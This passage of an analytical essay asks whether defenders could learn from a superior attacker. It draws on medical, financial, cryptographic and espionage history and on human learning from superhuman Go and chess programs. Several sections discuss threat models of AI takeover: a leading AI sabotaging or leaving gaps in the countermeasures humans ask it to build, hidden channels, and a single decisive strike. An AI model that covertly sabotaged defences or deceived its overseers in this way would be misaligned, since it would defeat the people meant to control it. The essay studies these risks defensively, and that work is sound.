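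The first clinic trained medical students, who also dissected corpses, while the second trained midwives, who didn't. In March 1847 a colleague of Semmelweis's died after a student's knife cut him during an autopsy, and his illness resembled childbed fever. Semmelweis concluded that students were carrying something from the corpses on their hands. In mid-May he made them wash their hands in a solution of chlorinated lime, which he chose because it removed the smell of the corpses. Mortality in the first clinic fell from 18% in April to about 2% in June. In 1848 it was 1.3%, the same as in the second clinic.

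Semmelweis's explanation was only partly right. He blamed decaying matter, not living germs, and at first he thought it came only from corpses. That October, doctors examined a woman with a discharging cancer and then examined the other women in the row without disinfecting their hands. Eleven of the twelve died. Semmelweis extended his disinfection rule to cover contact with living patients. His first defence had missed one way the disease spread because his idea of the cause was too narrow, and he learned this from further deaths.

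Snow and Semmelweis had some theory, so neither case shows that investigators can do without it. But a guess about how the disease spread was enough to start with, and they didn't need to know what was being transmitted.

### Halting a market before explaining its fall

Defenders can sometimes act on a harm without finding out which of several causes produced it. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by almost 1,000 points, about 9%, and recovered most of the loss within minutes. Some shares briefly traded for a cent.

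The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American share markets, approved a new defence, known as a *circuit breaker*, on 10 June. It required exchanges to pause trading in a large company's share for five minutes if the price moved by 10% or more within five minutes. The official report on the crash, by staff of the Commission and the futures market regulator, did not come out until 30 September. It emphasised one investor's automated sale of 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. In 2015, American prosecutors charged a trader in London who had been placing deceptive orders that day, and economists have disagreed about how much he contributed to the crash.

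A circuit breaker reacts to the price, whatever moved it, so nobody has to settle that argument before using one. It is a *mechanism-agnostic defence*, one that works without knowledge of how the attack produces its effect. The crash provided some evidence that pauses work. The futures exchange already had an automatic rule, which stopped trading for five seconds while prices were still falling. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to recover. This is only one episode, and the price might have recovered anyway.

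The rule could not stop a slow fall, and a trader who wanted to cause damage could keep each movement just below the threshold. A later version produced nearly 1,300 pauses on 24 August 2015, many in funds that hold a basket of shares, and these pauses made it harder for traders to value the funds. The circuit breaker treats a malfunction in the same way as a market that has good reason to fall, whereas a defence based on an understanding of the cause might have distinguished them.

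### Losing the cure for scurvy

Defenders can also lose a working defence if they don't know why it works. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind divided twelve sailors with scurvy into six pairs and gave each pair a different treatment. The two who received oranges and lemons recovered fastest. From 1795 the British navy issued lemon juice generally, and scurvy almost disappeared from its ships.

Many doctors thought the acid in the juice prevented scurvy. In the 1860s the navy switched from Mediterranean lemons to limes from British colonies in the West Indies. Limes are at least as acidic as lemons, so by this theory the change was harmless. But scurvy is caused by a lack of vitamin C. In 1918 researchers in London found that fresh lime juice was only about a quarter as effective against it as fresh lemon juice. Storage and processing had also destroyed much of the vitamin C in the navy's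 lime juice.

Hardly anyone noticed, because steamships had shortened voyages and most sailors got fresh food before they could fall ill. But members of polar expeditions got scurvy despite having lime juice, and some doctors then gave up on the juice instead of asking what had changed. Scurvy also broke out on Robert Scott's first Antarctic expedition, which sailed in 1901 with a senior doctor who believed that poison in badly tinned meat caused the disease and that traditional remedies were a delusion.

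The pessimists could fairly cite this case. The navy had a working defence for decades, but without the right explanation it couldn't tell which features mattered, so it made a change that kept the sourness but lost the vitamin. An enemy who understood the defence better than the defenders could encourage a similar mistake, perhaps by offering a cheaper substitute.

Researchers recovered from the mistake by finding a better way to run comparisons. In 1907 two Norwegians, Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich, found that guinea pigs get scurvy. They could now cause scurvy in as many animals as they liked and vary one food at a time. They still didn't know about vitamin C, which chemists isolated about twenty years later, but they could test foods without waiting for scurvy to break out on an expedition.

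### What a thinking attacker can take away

Snow and Semmelweis could study events that kept happening and people who escaped them, and Semmelweis could also change one thing at a time. Naval doctors in the late nineteenth century had few of these advantages. Outbreaks were rare, everybody on an expedition ate much the same food, and doctors could not experiment on sledging parties in the Arctic. Regulators after the flash crash had only one event to study, but they could see the harm directly in the prices and rehearse a trading pause whenever they wished.

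None of these defenders faced an enemy who was watching them investigate. An intelligent attacker could avoid reusing any route, so that investigators never saw a pattern. It could harm everybody, which would leave nobody to compare the victims with. It could also mislead investigators by sparing a group whose only common feature was irrelevant. An attacker behind Snow's cholera outbreak, for example, could have spared one street to make him investigate its paving.

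An attacker could spoil the defenders' experiments. The Germans did this in 1940 with mines that exploded only after several ships had passed, so a channel could look safe when it wasn't. An attacker might also use two routes at once, either of which was enough to do the damage. Defenders who closed only one would see no improvement and might wrongly conclude that it had nothing to do with the attack. They would have to close both together to see any effect, and ten suspected routes make 45 possible pairs to try.

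These tricks also have drawbacks for the attacker. If it uses each route only once, it can't repeat a success. If it spares some people as decoys, it harms fewer, and if it delays a weapon's effects, defenders have time to find the weapon. An attacker trying to do the most damage quickly will often have to leave the kind of evidence that Snow used. An attacker patient enough to do less damage at first, or powerful enough that the drawbacks don't matter, can leave much less evidence.

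### Counting the losses

A simple model with invented numbers helps show when the lack of an explanation matters. Suppose an attacker has forty methods, ten acting through each of four channels. Each method works only once, because defenders can always block an exact repeat. Every successful attack does equal harm.

If the defenders only learn to block the method they have just seen, they will suffer all forty attacks. If they can close a whole channel after one successful attack, they will suffer four, one in each channel. If they have no explanation and need three attacks per channel to identify it by comparison and experiment, they will suffer twelve. That is still far fewer than forty, so most of the benefit comes from closing whole channels.

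Closing a channel rarely blocks every attack through it. Degaussing left some of a ship's magnetic field in place, and Semmelweis's first rule did not prevent infections from living patients. If one method still works in each closed channel, the attacker can succeed once more in each.

| When the defenders close a channel | No method survives the closure | One method per channel survives |
|---|---:|---:|
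| Never | 40 | 40 |
| After one attack | 4 | 8 |
| After three attacks | 12 | 16 |

In general, if there are *c* channels, the defenders need *k* attacks to close each one, and *s* methods in each channel still work after it is closed, then the attacker can succeed up to *c*(*k* + *s*) times, as long as *k* + *s* is no more than the number of methods in a channel.

Suppose the defenders can survive fifteen successful attacks but not sixteen. If closures are perfect, they survive with or without an explanation, because they suffer at most twelve attacks. If one method survives in each channel, they suffer eight attacks with an explanation and sixteen without one, so they survive only if they have the explanation. The same is true for any tolerance from eight to fifteen. Below eight, they lose even if they understand everything at once, and at sixteen or more they survive either way.

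The pessimists' argument is therefore strongest for defenders who are neither very fragile nor very robust. In the model, defenders could also make up for the missing explanation by becoming able to absorb one more attack. Resilience, as Narayanan and Kapoor describe it, includes measures of this kind, such as limiting the damage from successful attacks, so these measures may sometimes replace understanding.

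The figure of sixteen assumes that the attacker saves its surviving methods until the defenders have closed the channels. An attacker that chose its methods at random might use some of the surviving methods early, when any method would have worked. In each channel there is a 30% chance that the surviving method is among the first three used. The slow defenders then suffer sixteen attacks only if this happens in none of the four channels. A random attacker therefore defeats them with a probability of 0.7 to the fourth power, or about 24%, while one that knows which methods will survive defeats them every time.

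The total rises if there is also a fifth channel, again with ten methods, that the defenders don't recognise as a route at all, perhaps some unnoticed property of their computer hardware. If they never find it, even the defenders who can explain everything else suffer eight attacks through the known channels and ten through the hidden one, eighteen in total. To stay within their tolerance of fifteen, they would have to find and close the hidden channel by the sixth attack through it, because one method would survive the closure and bring the total to fifteen.

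The model assumes that an explanation reduces *k* from three to one, but real values vary widely. Hundreds of women died before Semmelweis found how the disease spread, while regulators acted after a single crash. *k* is (*E* + *B*)/*N*, rounded up to a whole number, where *E*, *B* and *N* are, as before, the times needed to learn enough, to build a defence, and for the attacker to strike again. Even defenders who understand an attack immediately will suffer many more attacks if they take years to build a defence.

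Defenders often take years to adopt effective defences. Many obstetricians kept rejecting Semmelweis's conclusions long after the deaths in his clinic had fallen. In a comment on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025), Yudkowsky observes that even Covid-19 did not lead governments to shut down research that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone to invest heavily in fast defences. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree about the politics. In their later Knight Institute essay, they call the American government's record on resilience underwhelming, and recall that when computer worms first appeared, attackers were so far ahead for a while that fifteen-year-olds could bring down major websites. Defenders eventually caught up in that case, but catching up would come too late if an attacker could cause a catastrophe while ahead.

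### Defences that the attacker helps to build

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, accepts much of the channel reply in his comments on Buterin. He agrees that careful preparation could defeat any particular strategy, including a biological attack, and that a rival superintelligence on the human side could deploy the countermeasures in time. But he predicts that power will be too concentrated by then, and he fears that a friendly AI would lose if it were, say, six months behind the leading one. The leading AI might think of a strategy the defenders had missed, or sabotage their countermeasures. In the model's terms, the leading AI would have hidden channels and surviving methods to choose from.

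Another commenter, Abram Demski, points out that all the best AIs in the scenario are on the same side, and that people would rely on them to develop the defences. The AIs could fail to produce the defence that would stop them, or produce a poor version of it. A third, who writes as Viliam, imagines an AI that designs a virus and then sells people filters that stop every virus except that one. An attacker that builds the defence can leave a gap in it, so it doesn't have to search for a method that still works.

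Tom Davidson, who also took part in the discussion, thinks this sabotage would be risky for the AI. A company could ask its AI for the fifty most promising defences and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the experts had a very good idea that the AI had left out, the company would have reason to be suspicious. Kokotajlo replies that people wouldn't agree on which omissions were suspicious. Similarly, he says, OpenAI could be doing much more to prevent a concentration of power, but this doesn't convince most people that it has bad intentions, because they don't agree on what it ought to be doing.

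Davidson's test is most useful for a known channel, where experts can judge whether a proposed defence covers it. For example, they can check a filter against a range of particles without understanding how an AI designed it. The test is much less useful for a hidden channel, because experts who don't know that the channel exists won't notice if the AI leaves it off the list.

### When the first attack is decisive

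All of this assumes that the defenders survive the early attacks. Yudkowsky argues in item 3 of *AGI Ruin* that they wouldn't, so people have to get the alignment of AI right on the "first critical try", the first time they operate a system intelligent enough to kill everyone if its goals are wrong. They can learn a great deal from weaker systems beforehand, but a mistake on that try would kill them before they could learn from it. He writes that practically all of the real lethality comes from having to get it right on that first try.

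He agrees with the channel reply that the AI would need a channel, but thinks that one open channel would be enough and that the defenders wouldn't get to close it afterwards. In item 2 he says that a sufficiently capable system could gain overwhelming power through any "medium-bandwidth channel of causal influence", and one of his examples in item 3 is a system that can manipulate people and has some two-way connection with them.

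In the model, this means the defenders' tolerance is zero, so four successful attacks are as fatal as sixteen. Even if no single method is decisive, an attacker may be able to create this situation by saving up all forty methods and using them at once. The interval *N* is then zero, and all forty succeed before the defenders learn anything.

Defenders can still close channels before the first attack. But with no victims to compare, they have to work out which channels to close from general knowledge, rehearsals and incidents involving weaker AI. Yudkowsky doubts that weaker systems will reveal enough, because he expects some problems to appear only at higher levels of intelligence. He says researchers can provoke such a problem early only if they have correctly foreseen it.

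An attacker that relies on one decisive blow has a first critical try of its own. It must get many untested steps right in a world it knows only partly, and if it fails, survivors will have seen what it can do. A superintelligence might be able to reduce this risk by running simulations or small, unnoticed tests, but real-world tests give defenders something to detect. Kokotajlo himself says he could imagine a messy war in place of the clean strike in *AI 2027*. He still thinks humanity's prospects would be grim, because the AI would be both more skilled and in a stronger position. But a messy war would leave survivors with evidence to study, and the number of attacks they needed to see before they could close a channel would matter again.

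## What people have learned from superhuman play in chess and Go

Survivors of an attack by a superintelligence would have to learn from an opponent much better than they are. Chess and Go players have been doing this for about fifty years. They have complete records of games that no human could have played, and researchers have measured how much the players learned from them.

### Two chess endings

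In the 1970s Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, compiled one of the first endgame tables, for king and queen against king and rook. For every position, it gave the move that won fastest or held out longest. Textbooks treated the ending as a win for the queen, and the American grandmaster Walter Browne tried to demonstrate the win against Thompson's program. Perfect play from the position they started from needed 31 moves. Browne had fifty, because a player can claim a draw once fifty moves have passed without a capture or a pawn move.

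Browne failed at first because the program kept playing defences that masters had thought bad, such as moving the rook far from its own king, where they expected the queen to capture it. He studied the ending, tried again, and won the rook on the fiftieth move, just within the limit, though he still played much less efficiently than the table.

A different ending, two bishops against a knight, was much harder to learn. Since the mid-nineteenth century, players had believed that the side with the knight could draw by setting up a particular formation near a corner. Thompson's table for this ending, finished in 1983, showed that the bishops nearly always win, although they may need up to 66 moves. The AI researchers Donald Michie and Ivan Bratko tested whether a person could master the ending from the table, with John Roycroft, a leading expert on chess endings, as their subject. He had months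 to study and could look up the best move in any position, but he never mastered it.

The endings differ in how easily a player can tell whether he is making progress. With a queen against a rook, he can aim for well-known positions in which the side with the rook has to move and every move soon loses the rook. He can learn a few ways of reaching them and judge his progress by how close he is. With two bishops against a knight, he can understand the beginning, when the bishops drive the defender out of its corner, and the end, when they trap the knight. In between, the pieces shift around for a long time with no visible gain, and a small slip lets the defender settle into another corner. The table may show that the player is forty moves from winning, but he can't see anything on the board that makes it forty rather than fifty.

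Roycroft's failure is some of the best evidence the pessimists have from games. He was an expert who could look up perfect answers as often as he liked, yet he still couldn't explain most of the method. But he was one man studying one ending, and the ending may be a brute fact of the kind discussed earlier, with no short explanation. He also didn't need an explanation to play the ending well, as long as he could copy moves from the table.

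### Professional Go players after AlphaGo

Go has far too many positions for a complete table. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game amazed the commentators. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo estimated a one in 10,000 chance that a human would play that move.

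In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (2016), written during the match, Yudkowsky argued that Go was rich enough to show strong cognitive uncontainability on a small scale. Professionals saw AlphaGo's exact moves and still couldn't recognise them as powerful, "not in advance and sometimes not even after the fact". Positions that looked level to them may have been nearly lost, because AlphaGo was maximising its chance of winning rather than its margin of victory. After AlphaGo lost the fourth game, he warned that its even-looking games might be a quirk of the algorithm, and that it would take some years to find out.

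When he wrote this, "after the fact" meant a few days. Professionals have since had years to study such programs, which have also become much stronger. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* gives AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, a rating of 5,185 and reports that no human has passed 3,900. By the usual rating formula, a player rated 3,900 should win about one game in 1,600 against it.

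People have nevertheless learned a good deal. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they used KataGo, a superhuman program that anyone can download, to compare the player's chance of winning after the move with the chance after KataGo's own choice. The quality of human moves changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017.

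Players also began to depart from known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Shin and colleagues found the first move in each game that departed from every earlier game in their records. Before AlphaGo, these new moves scored about 0.61 points lower on their quality index than other moves, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. After AlphaGo, they scored only about 0.09 points lower.

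Professionals apparently learned something general enough to use in new positions, rather than just memorising the programs' moves. Their play improved even on the roughly 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice. It also improved after the twentieth move, by which point 99% of games had reached a sequence nobody had played before. Players also responded better when an opponent departed from the program's preferred line, where they couldn't have been following a memorised sequence.

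KataGo's evaluations may favour people who play like KataGo, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Its evaluations are still more reliable than any human's, because it beats even the best human players.

### Watching moves and asking questions

After AlphaGo's victory, players could study its games but could only guess at the reasons for its moves. Leela Zero, a free program released in October 2017, also showed the alternative moves it had evaluated, its estimated chance of winning with each, and the continuation it predicted. In *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, Shin, Kim and Kim (2021) used the gap between AlphaGo's victory and Leela Zero's release to study which kind of information helped players.

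Researchers studied 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals from 2014 to 2020. On average, a move lowered the player's chance of winning by 3.52 percentage points compared with Leela Zero's choice. This loss barely changed in the year and a half after AlphaGo's victory. It fell markedly after Leela Zero came out, but only in each player's first fifty moves of a game. From the 51st move to the 140th, the professionals played no better than before.

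Military service provided a useful comparison. South Korean men have to serve for 18 to 24 months, and some professionals had no access to the programs during that time. These players did not improve significantly after Leela Zero's release, while those who had access did. The comparison is imperfect because soldiers also have less time to play and to study with other professionals.

Shin and colleagues conclude that players learned from the program's reasoning rather than its actions. That conclusion may be too strong. Leela Zero provided numerical evaluations and likely continuations, not reasons in words, and a player could try another move and see how they changed. Players also had far more superhuman games to study once they could generate their own. The benefit could have come from the evaluations, the extra games or the freedom to experiment, and the timing of the two events isn't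 enough to separate these explanations.

For defenders, the freedom to experiment matters most here. A Go player with Leela Zero can try different moves in a position and see how the program responds, much as the thirteenth-century investigator could test his running air conditioner. Someone who has only the record of AlphaGo's games can study the moves it played but can't test how it would have answered others.

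Even with a program that answered every question, players took time to learn, and defenders in a war might not have as much time. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, found the largest gains early in the game, when players are most uncertain. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of this research, reports that players improved by about half a percentage point in the first year and by two points before levelling off after a little under two years. Younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

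The lack of progress later in the game resembles Roycroft's trouble with the bishops. People learned when they could find patterns that repeated. Openings recur, so a lesson from one game applies to many others. By the middle of a game, the position is usually unlike any the player has studied, and there are too many possibilities to work through.

People can also learn from moves alone if the idea behind them is short. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) paid 1,155 volunteers to find paths through networks of linked points, where each link added to or subtracted from their score. The best strategy was to accept several losses at the start to reach links worth 400 points each, but most people avoided the losses and never discovered those links. Of the 600 people in groups without a machine,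 only one found the strategy independently. A learning program found it in less than five minutes, after training on a thousand networks.

In another fifteen groups, three such programs took part in the first of five generations. Later players could choose someone from the previous generation to watch and copy, knowing how well each had scored but not which were machines. All fifteen groups picked up the strategy at first, and nine kept it through the last generation. About 30% to 50% of the players in each generation could also describe the strategy in writing.

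Brinkmann and colleagues designed the task to have a strategy that was hard to find and easy to learn, so we can't infer from their result how often real discoveries are like that. But it does show that people can easily learn some methods by watching, even if they usually wouldn't discover them. Six groups later lost the strategy, even though it can be stated in one sentence.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

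DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself, yet it arrived at many ideas that people already had. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* describes how researchers could recover these ideas from the numbers inside its neural network. Such networks may also contain ideas that people don't have. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another strong chess network. They detected human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65% in its deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength. Failing to find a human concept in the deeper layers doesn't prove that people couldn't learn what those layers contain.

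In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar ideas and teach them to four grandmasters, all of whom held or had held world championship titles.

AlphaZero represents each chess position internally as a long list of numbers. Before moving, it explores many possible continuations and prefers one of them. Let *z*⁺ be the list for a position in the preferred continuation, and *z*⁻ the list for the position at the same depth in a worse one. Schut and colleagues looked for another list of numbers, *v*, such that

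*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

at every step. The dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results, so *v* works like a gauge of how much of something a position contains. The inequality says that the preferred plan contains at least as much of it throughout. For plans that worked by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, they reversed the inequality. They also favoured lists made up mostly of zeros, so that each *v* would pick out as little as possible besides the concept.

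This produced many candidates, including familiar ideas and some that applied to only one position. To find the useful ones, Schut and colleagues took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the finished program in positions illustrating a concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then compared the rest with patterns from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's own games, and kept only those that AlphaZero's patterns consistently accounted for better. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, leaving fewer than one in fifty of the original set.

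The grandmasters first tried puzzles based on three or four of the surviving concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions, without a description of the concepts, and tried new puzzles based on the same ones. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
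| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. Of the thirteen concepts, they did better on eight, the same on three and worse on two.

One puzzle shows the kind of idea they were learning. A grandmaster chose to develop his bishop to a sensible central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, provoking Black into pushing a pawn to chase it away, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This seemingly pointless detour weakened the shelter around Black's king, so White could give up the queen several moves later for a bishop and a knight. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would have lost. A club player can follow this once someone points it out, though a world-class grandmaster missed it.

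The general concept is much harder to state. Schut and colleagues give a second puzzle as an example of it, but admit that it isn't immediately clear what the two puzzles have in common. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles before studying it and two of four afterwards. So he may have learned to use an idea that neither he nor the researchers could define, much as Semmelweis could prevent infections without knowing what caused them.

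The experiment was small and had no control group that took the second set of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. Some of the improvement might have come from the second set being easier, or from a general readiness to look for strange moves. The selection of concepts is a bigger limitation for questions about superintelligence. The grandmasters saw only ideas that had already been taught successfully to another program, so we learn from their success that some superhuman ideas can be taught to people, but very little about how many can.

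### A weakness that programs can't unlearn

People sometimes understand an attack and still can't build a defence. The best example is a program that researchers trained a few years ago solely to beat KataGo. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The program learned to make KataGo form a ring of stones around a smaller group, and then surrounded the ring. KataGo misjudged the danger until it was too late to save the ring. The program won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo that examined 4,096 positions before each move, although 64 are enough for superhuman play.

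This *cyclic attack* is a clear attack class that people have no trouble understanding. Human experts can copy it and easily teach novices to defend against it. But this understanding was not enough to make KataGo safe within weeks.

KataGo's developer began adding examples of the attack to its training games in December 2022. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found that a program trained this way never lost to the original attacker. They then trained the attacker further, using 8% as much computing power as the defence had needed, and it won 92% of its games with a slight variation on the old method. The attack was less reliable against a May 2024 version of KataGo, which had trained on more examples, but another cyclic attacker won 56% of games even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.

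Tseng and colleagues also trained KataGo against an attacker, retrained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. The final version of KataGo beat nearly all the attacks it had met in those rounds. But a new attacker that had not taken part in them beat it 81% of the time when KataGo examined 512 positions per move. This attacker also used a cyclic attack, and training it took less than 5% of the computing power used for the defence. To a human, the differences between these attacks are subtle, and all of them are about equally easy to stop.

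Most Go programs process the board in small overlapping patches, which might make it difficult to recognise a large ring. Tseng and colleagues trained a program whose network can relate distant parts of the board directly, but cyclic attacks beat it too. They suspect that the weakness comes from self-play. A program that plays only against copies of itself may never have its mistakes about rings exposed, because its opponent makes the same mistakes.

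KataGo kept learning to block individual methods of attack when it needed to learn to block the whole class. The researchers knew what the attacks had in common, but they could teach this to the program only through examples, and it learned something narrower from them. Building the defence was harder than understanding the attack. The same problem could arise if people had to protect a complicated AI system from a more capable one, since they might understand an attack without being able to teach the system to block it.

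The arms race did reduce the attackers' success when KataGo searched more deeply, and none of the three defences was a hand-written check for endangered rings. Such a check might work better than training, because a person could write the general idea into it directly. But it wouldn't necessarily make KataGo safe, because Tseng and colleagues also found a "gift" attack unrelated to rings. KataGo gives away two stones as if it could recapture, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids it. This attack won 91% of games against a December 2023 version of KataGo searching 512 positions per move.

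A superhuman attacker might have blind spots that people could exploit. After AlphaGo lost a game in 2016, Yudkowsky guessed that it was "superhuman with bugs", and KataGo fits that description. But the researchers found KataGo's blind spots by playing it an enormous number of times, and they could run its network on any position they liked. People are unlikely to have a private copy of a hostile superintelligence to test in this way.

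### How games differ from real attacks

Games give people better conditions for learning than most attacks would. Players know every rule and have a record of every move. A move in Go can affect the game only by changing the board, so nobody has to work out what it acted on, whereas an attack could work through a hidden channel. Players can also replay a lost position as often as they like, while investigators of an attack may have one ruined building and a few damaged computers.

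The programs didn't try to hide anything, either. Yudkowsky suspected that AlphaGo had no model of human beings and played Lee Sedol as though he were another copy of itself. DeepMind's researchers could examine AlphaZero's network and have it produce as many examples as they wanted. Success in learning from these programs is therefore weak evidence that people could learn from an attacker that was trying to mislead them. The failures are more informative. If Roycroft couldn't master an ending with a perfect table in front of him, and professionals couldn't improve their middle game with Leela Zero, worse conditions would hardly have helped them.

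In another way, games are harder for defenders. A Go player who understands the program's winning strategy still has to beat it at Go, and he will almost certainly lose the next game too. Defenders outside games can often close the channel an attack uses, but he can't remove the program's stones or close off the part of the board where he keeps getting into trouble.

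## Hostile acts that victims could not explain

A Go player who loses to a machine knows that he has lost and has a record of every move. Victims of spies and saboteurs often have neither advantage, so their experience is a harder test of whether people can learn from an opponent who knows more than they do. Some attackers have been ten or fifteen years ahead of their victims in one narrow subject and had good reason to keep their lead secret, though no human attacker has been as far ahead as pessimists expect a superintelligence to be.

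### A cipher with unexplained tables

In the early 1970s a banking customer asked IBM for a way to encrypt messages between cash machines and a central computer. The American government adopted the resulting cipher as a national standard in 1977, calling it the Data Encryption Standard (DES). The government published the whole algorithm but not the reasons for its design, and outsiders could not tell why IBM had chosen the numbers in its eight central tables.

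DES encrypts 64 bits of a message at a time, in sixteen rounds, using a secret 56-bit key. In each round it combines part of the message with part of the key, divides the result into groups of six bits, and looks up each group in one of the tables, which replaces it with four bits. The cipher's security depends on these tables, because every other step only adds or rearranges bits, which an attacker could undo with simple algebra.

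Coppersmith (1994), who helped design the tables, explained in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that the team chose them to defeat an attack now called *differential cryptanalysis*. The team knew about the attack by 1974, but kept its reasons secret after discussions with the National Security Agency, the American codebreaking agency. Publishing them would have revealed the attack, which worked against many other ciphers. The secrecy led many people to suspect that DES contained a trap door, a weakness known only to insiders.

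In differential cryptanalysis, the attacker gets the target to encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a way he has chosen. Suppose that the pieces of the two messages on their way to a table are *a* and *b*, and that DES combines each with the same six key bits, *k*. The combining operation, written ⊕, gives 0 where two bits agree and 1 where they differ, so

(*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*.

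Because the key cancels out, the attacker knows the difference between the two inputs to the table, even though he doesn't know the inputs themselves. If the table usually turns that difference into one particular output difference, he can guess the difference entering the next round, and continue this way to the end. If the two encrypted messages differ as he predicted, his guesses were probably right, and he can use them to work out bits of the key.

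The designers made such guesses unreliable. For any given input difference, a table has 32 possible pairs of inputs, and no more than eight of them may produce the same output difference. The attacker therefore guesses correctly at most a quarter of the time. The designers also made differences spread, so that he has to guess for at least 1.6 tables per round on average. He can get around the first and last few rounds, but twelve remain. He therefore has to make about nineteen guesses, and the chance that all of them are right is at most one in 4¹⁹, or about one in 275 billion. According to an estimate that Coppersmith cites, breaking DES this way would take about 160 trillion chosen messages, and the attacker would have to get the machine that holds the key to encrypt them all.

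Outsiders worked this out only around 1990. Bert den Boer used some of the ideas in 1988 against FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese company NTT, and Sean Murphy published the method in 1990. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, who had been studying it since 1988, soon published several papers. They write in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* that Coppersmith revealed his team's earlier knowledge shortly before the book went to the publishers.

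This is the closest real counterpart to showing somebody the sketch of an air conditioner. Experts had the complete design of DES for about thirteen years without knowing what its most important part, the tables, was for, and many of them suspected that the tables hid a weakness when they actually made the cipher stronger. This is good evidence for the pessimists' view that people can examine something in full and still not understand it. But the central idea fits in one line of algebra, and several researchers discovered it within a few years of one another. Not knowing it didn't harm DES's users either, because the tables protected them from an attack they had never heard of.

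The designers of other ciphers were in more danger because they didn't know that differences between messages could reveal a key. Someone who knew the technique could have read messages encrypted with a cipher like FEAL, and its designers could have checked their work line by line without finding the weakness.

Even so, cautious users could have protected themselves. Some installations encrypted each message three times with DES, using two keys. Coppersmith points out that this makes trying every key much harder and differential cryptanalysis hopeless, because the attacker's guesses have to hold through many more rounds. A bank that encrypted three times only because it thought a 56-bit key was too short would also have been protected against the secret attack.

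### The carved seal in Moscow

In August 1945 Soviet schoolchildren gave the American ambassador in Moscow, Averell Harriman, a wooden carving of the Great Seal of the United States. It hung in the ambassador's residence for seven years with a listening device inside.

The device was a small metal cavity with a thin membrane at one end and an antenna attached. It had no battery or wires, and it gave out no signal unless Soviet operators aimed a radio beam at the building. The antenna then sent part of the beam back. Voices in the room made the membrane vibrate, which changed the cavity's electrical properties and so altered the returning signal. The operators could recover the conversation from those changes.

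The Americans expected the Russians to bug the residence and searched it for microphones, wires and transmitters. They found nothing, even after British and American radio operators in Moscow had picked up conversations that seemed to come from inside. In September 1952, technicians asked a later ambassador, George Kennan, to dictate an old despatch aloud in his study. While he talked, one of them used a receiver to trace the signal to the wall behind the seal, and then to the seal itself.

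The Americans still didn't know how the device worked, but they had already stopped it by taking it off the wall, which didn't require that knowledge. American laboratories studied it, as did Peter Wright, a British scientist who later joined the security service MI5, and the British eventually built their own version. The laboratory work was useful against other devices of the same kind because it taught defenders to look for incoming radio beams as well as outgoing transmissions.

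Keeping secrets out of ordinary rooms would have been a simpler defence than looking for radio beams, and it would have protected diplomats from any listening device in those rooms. A search for radio beams would have missed wired microphones, and in 1964 the Americans discovered more than forty microphones hidden in their Moscow embassy.

### Blaming the warning receiver

In 1943, German submarine commanders had the wrong explanation for their losses. The year before, British aircraft had begun to catch U-boats on the surface at night in the Bay of Biscay, using radar with a wavelength of about 1.5 metres. The German navy responded with Metox, a receiver that warned crews when such radar was close. It worked well until early 1943, when Allied aircraft began using radar with a wavelength of about 10 centimetres, which Metox could not detect. Aircraft again appeared without warning. In May,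 Germany lost 41 U-boats.

The Germans had some of the evidence they needed, because in February they had recovered a ten-centimetre radar set from a British bomber that crashed near Rotterdam. But that summer a captured British airman told his interrogators that aircraft were homing in on radiation from Metox. German engineers tested Metox and found that it did give off radiation an aircraft could detect. In August the navy told crews to stop using it and hurried out replacements that radiated less but still received on the old wavelengths. Receivers for the ten-centimetre wavelength started to reach the boats only in the autumn.

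The engineers had shown only that aircraft could find a U-boat by its Metox receiver, which didn't prove that they were doing so. A better test would have been to send some boats out with the receiver switched off and compare their losses with the others', much as John Snow compared London's water companies. A commander losing boats every week might not have waited for the result, but the test would probably have shown that switching Metox off didn't help.

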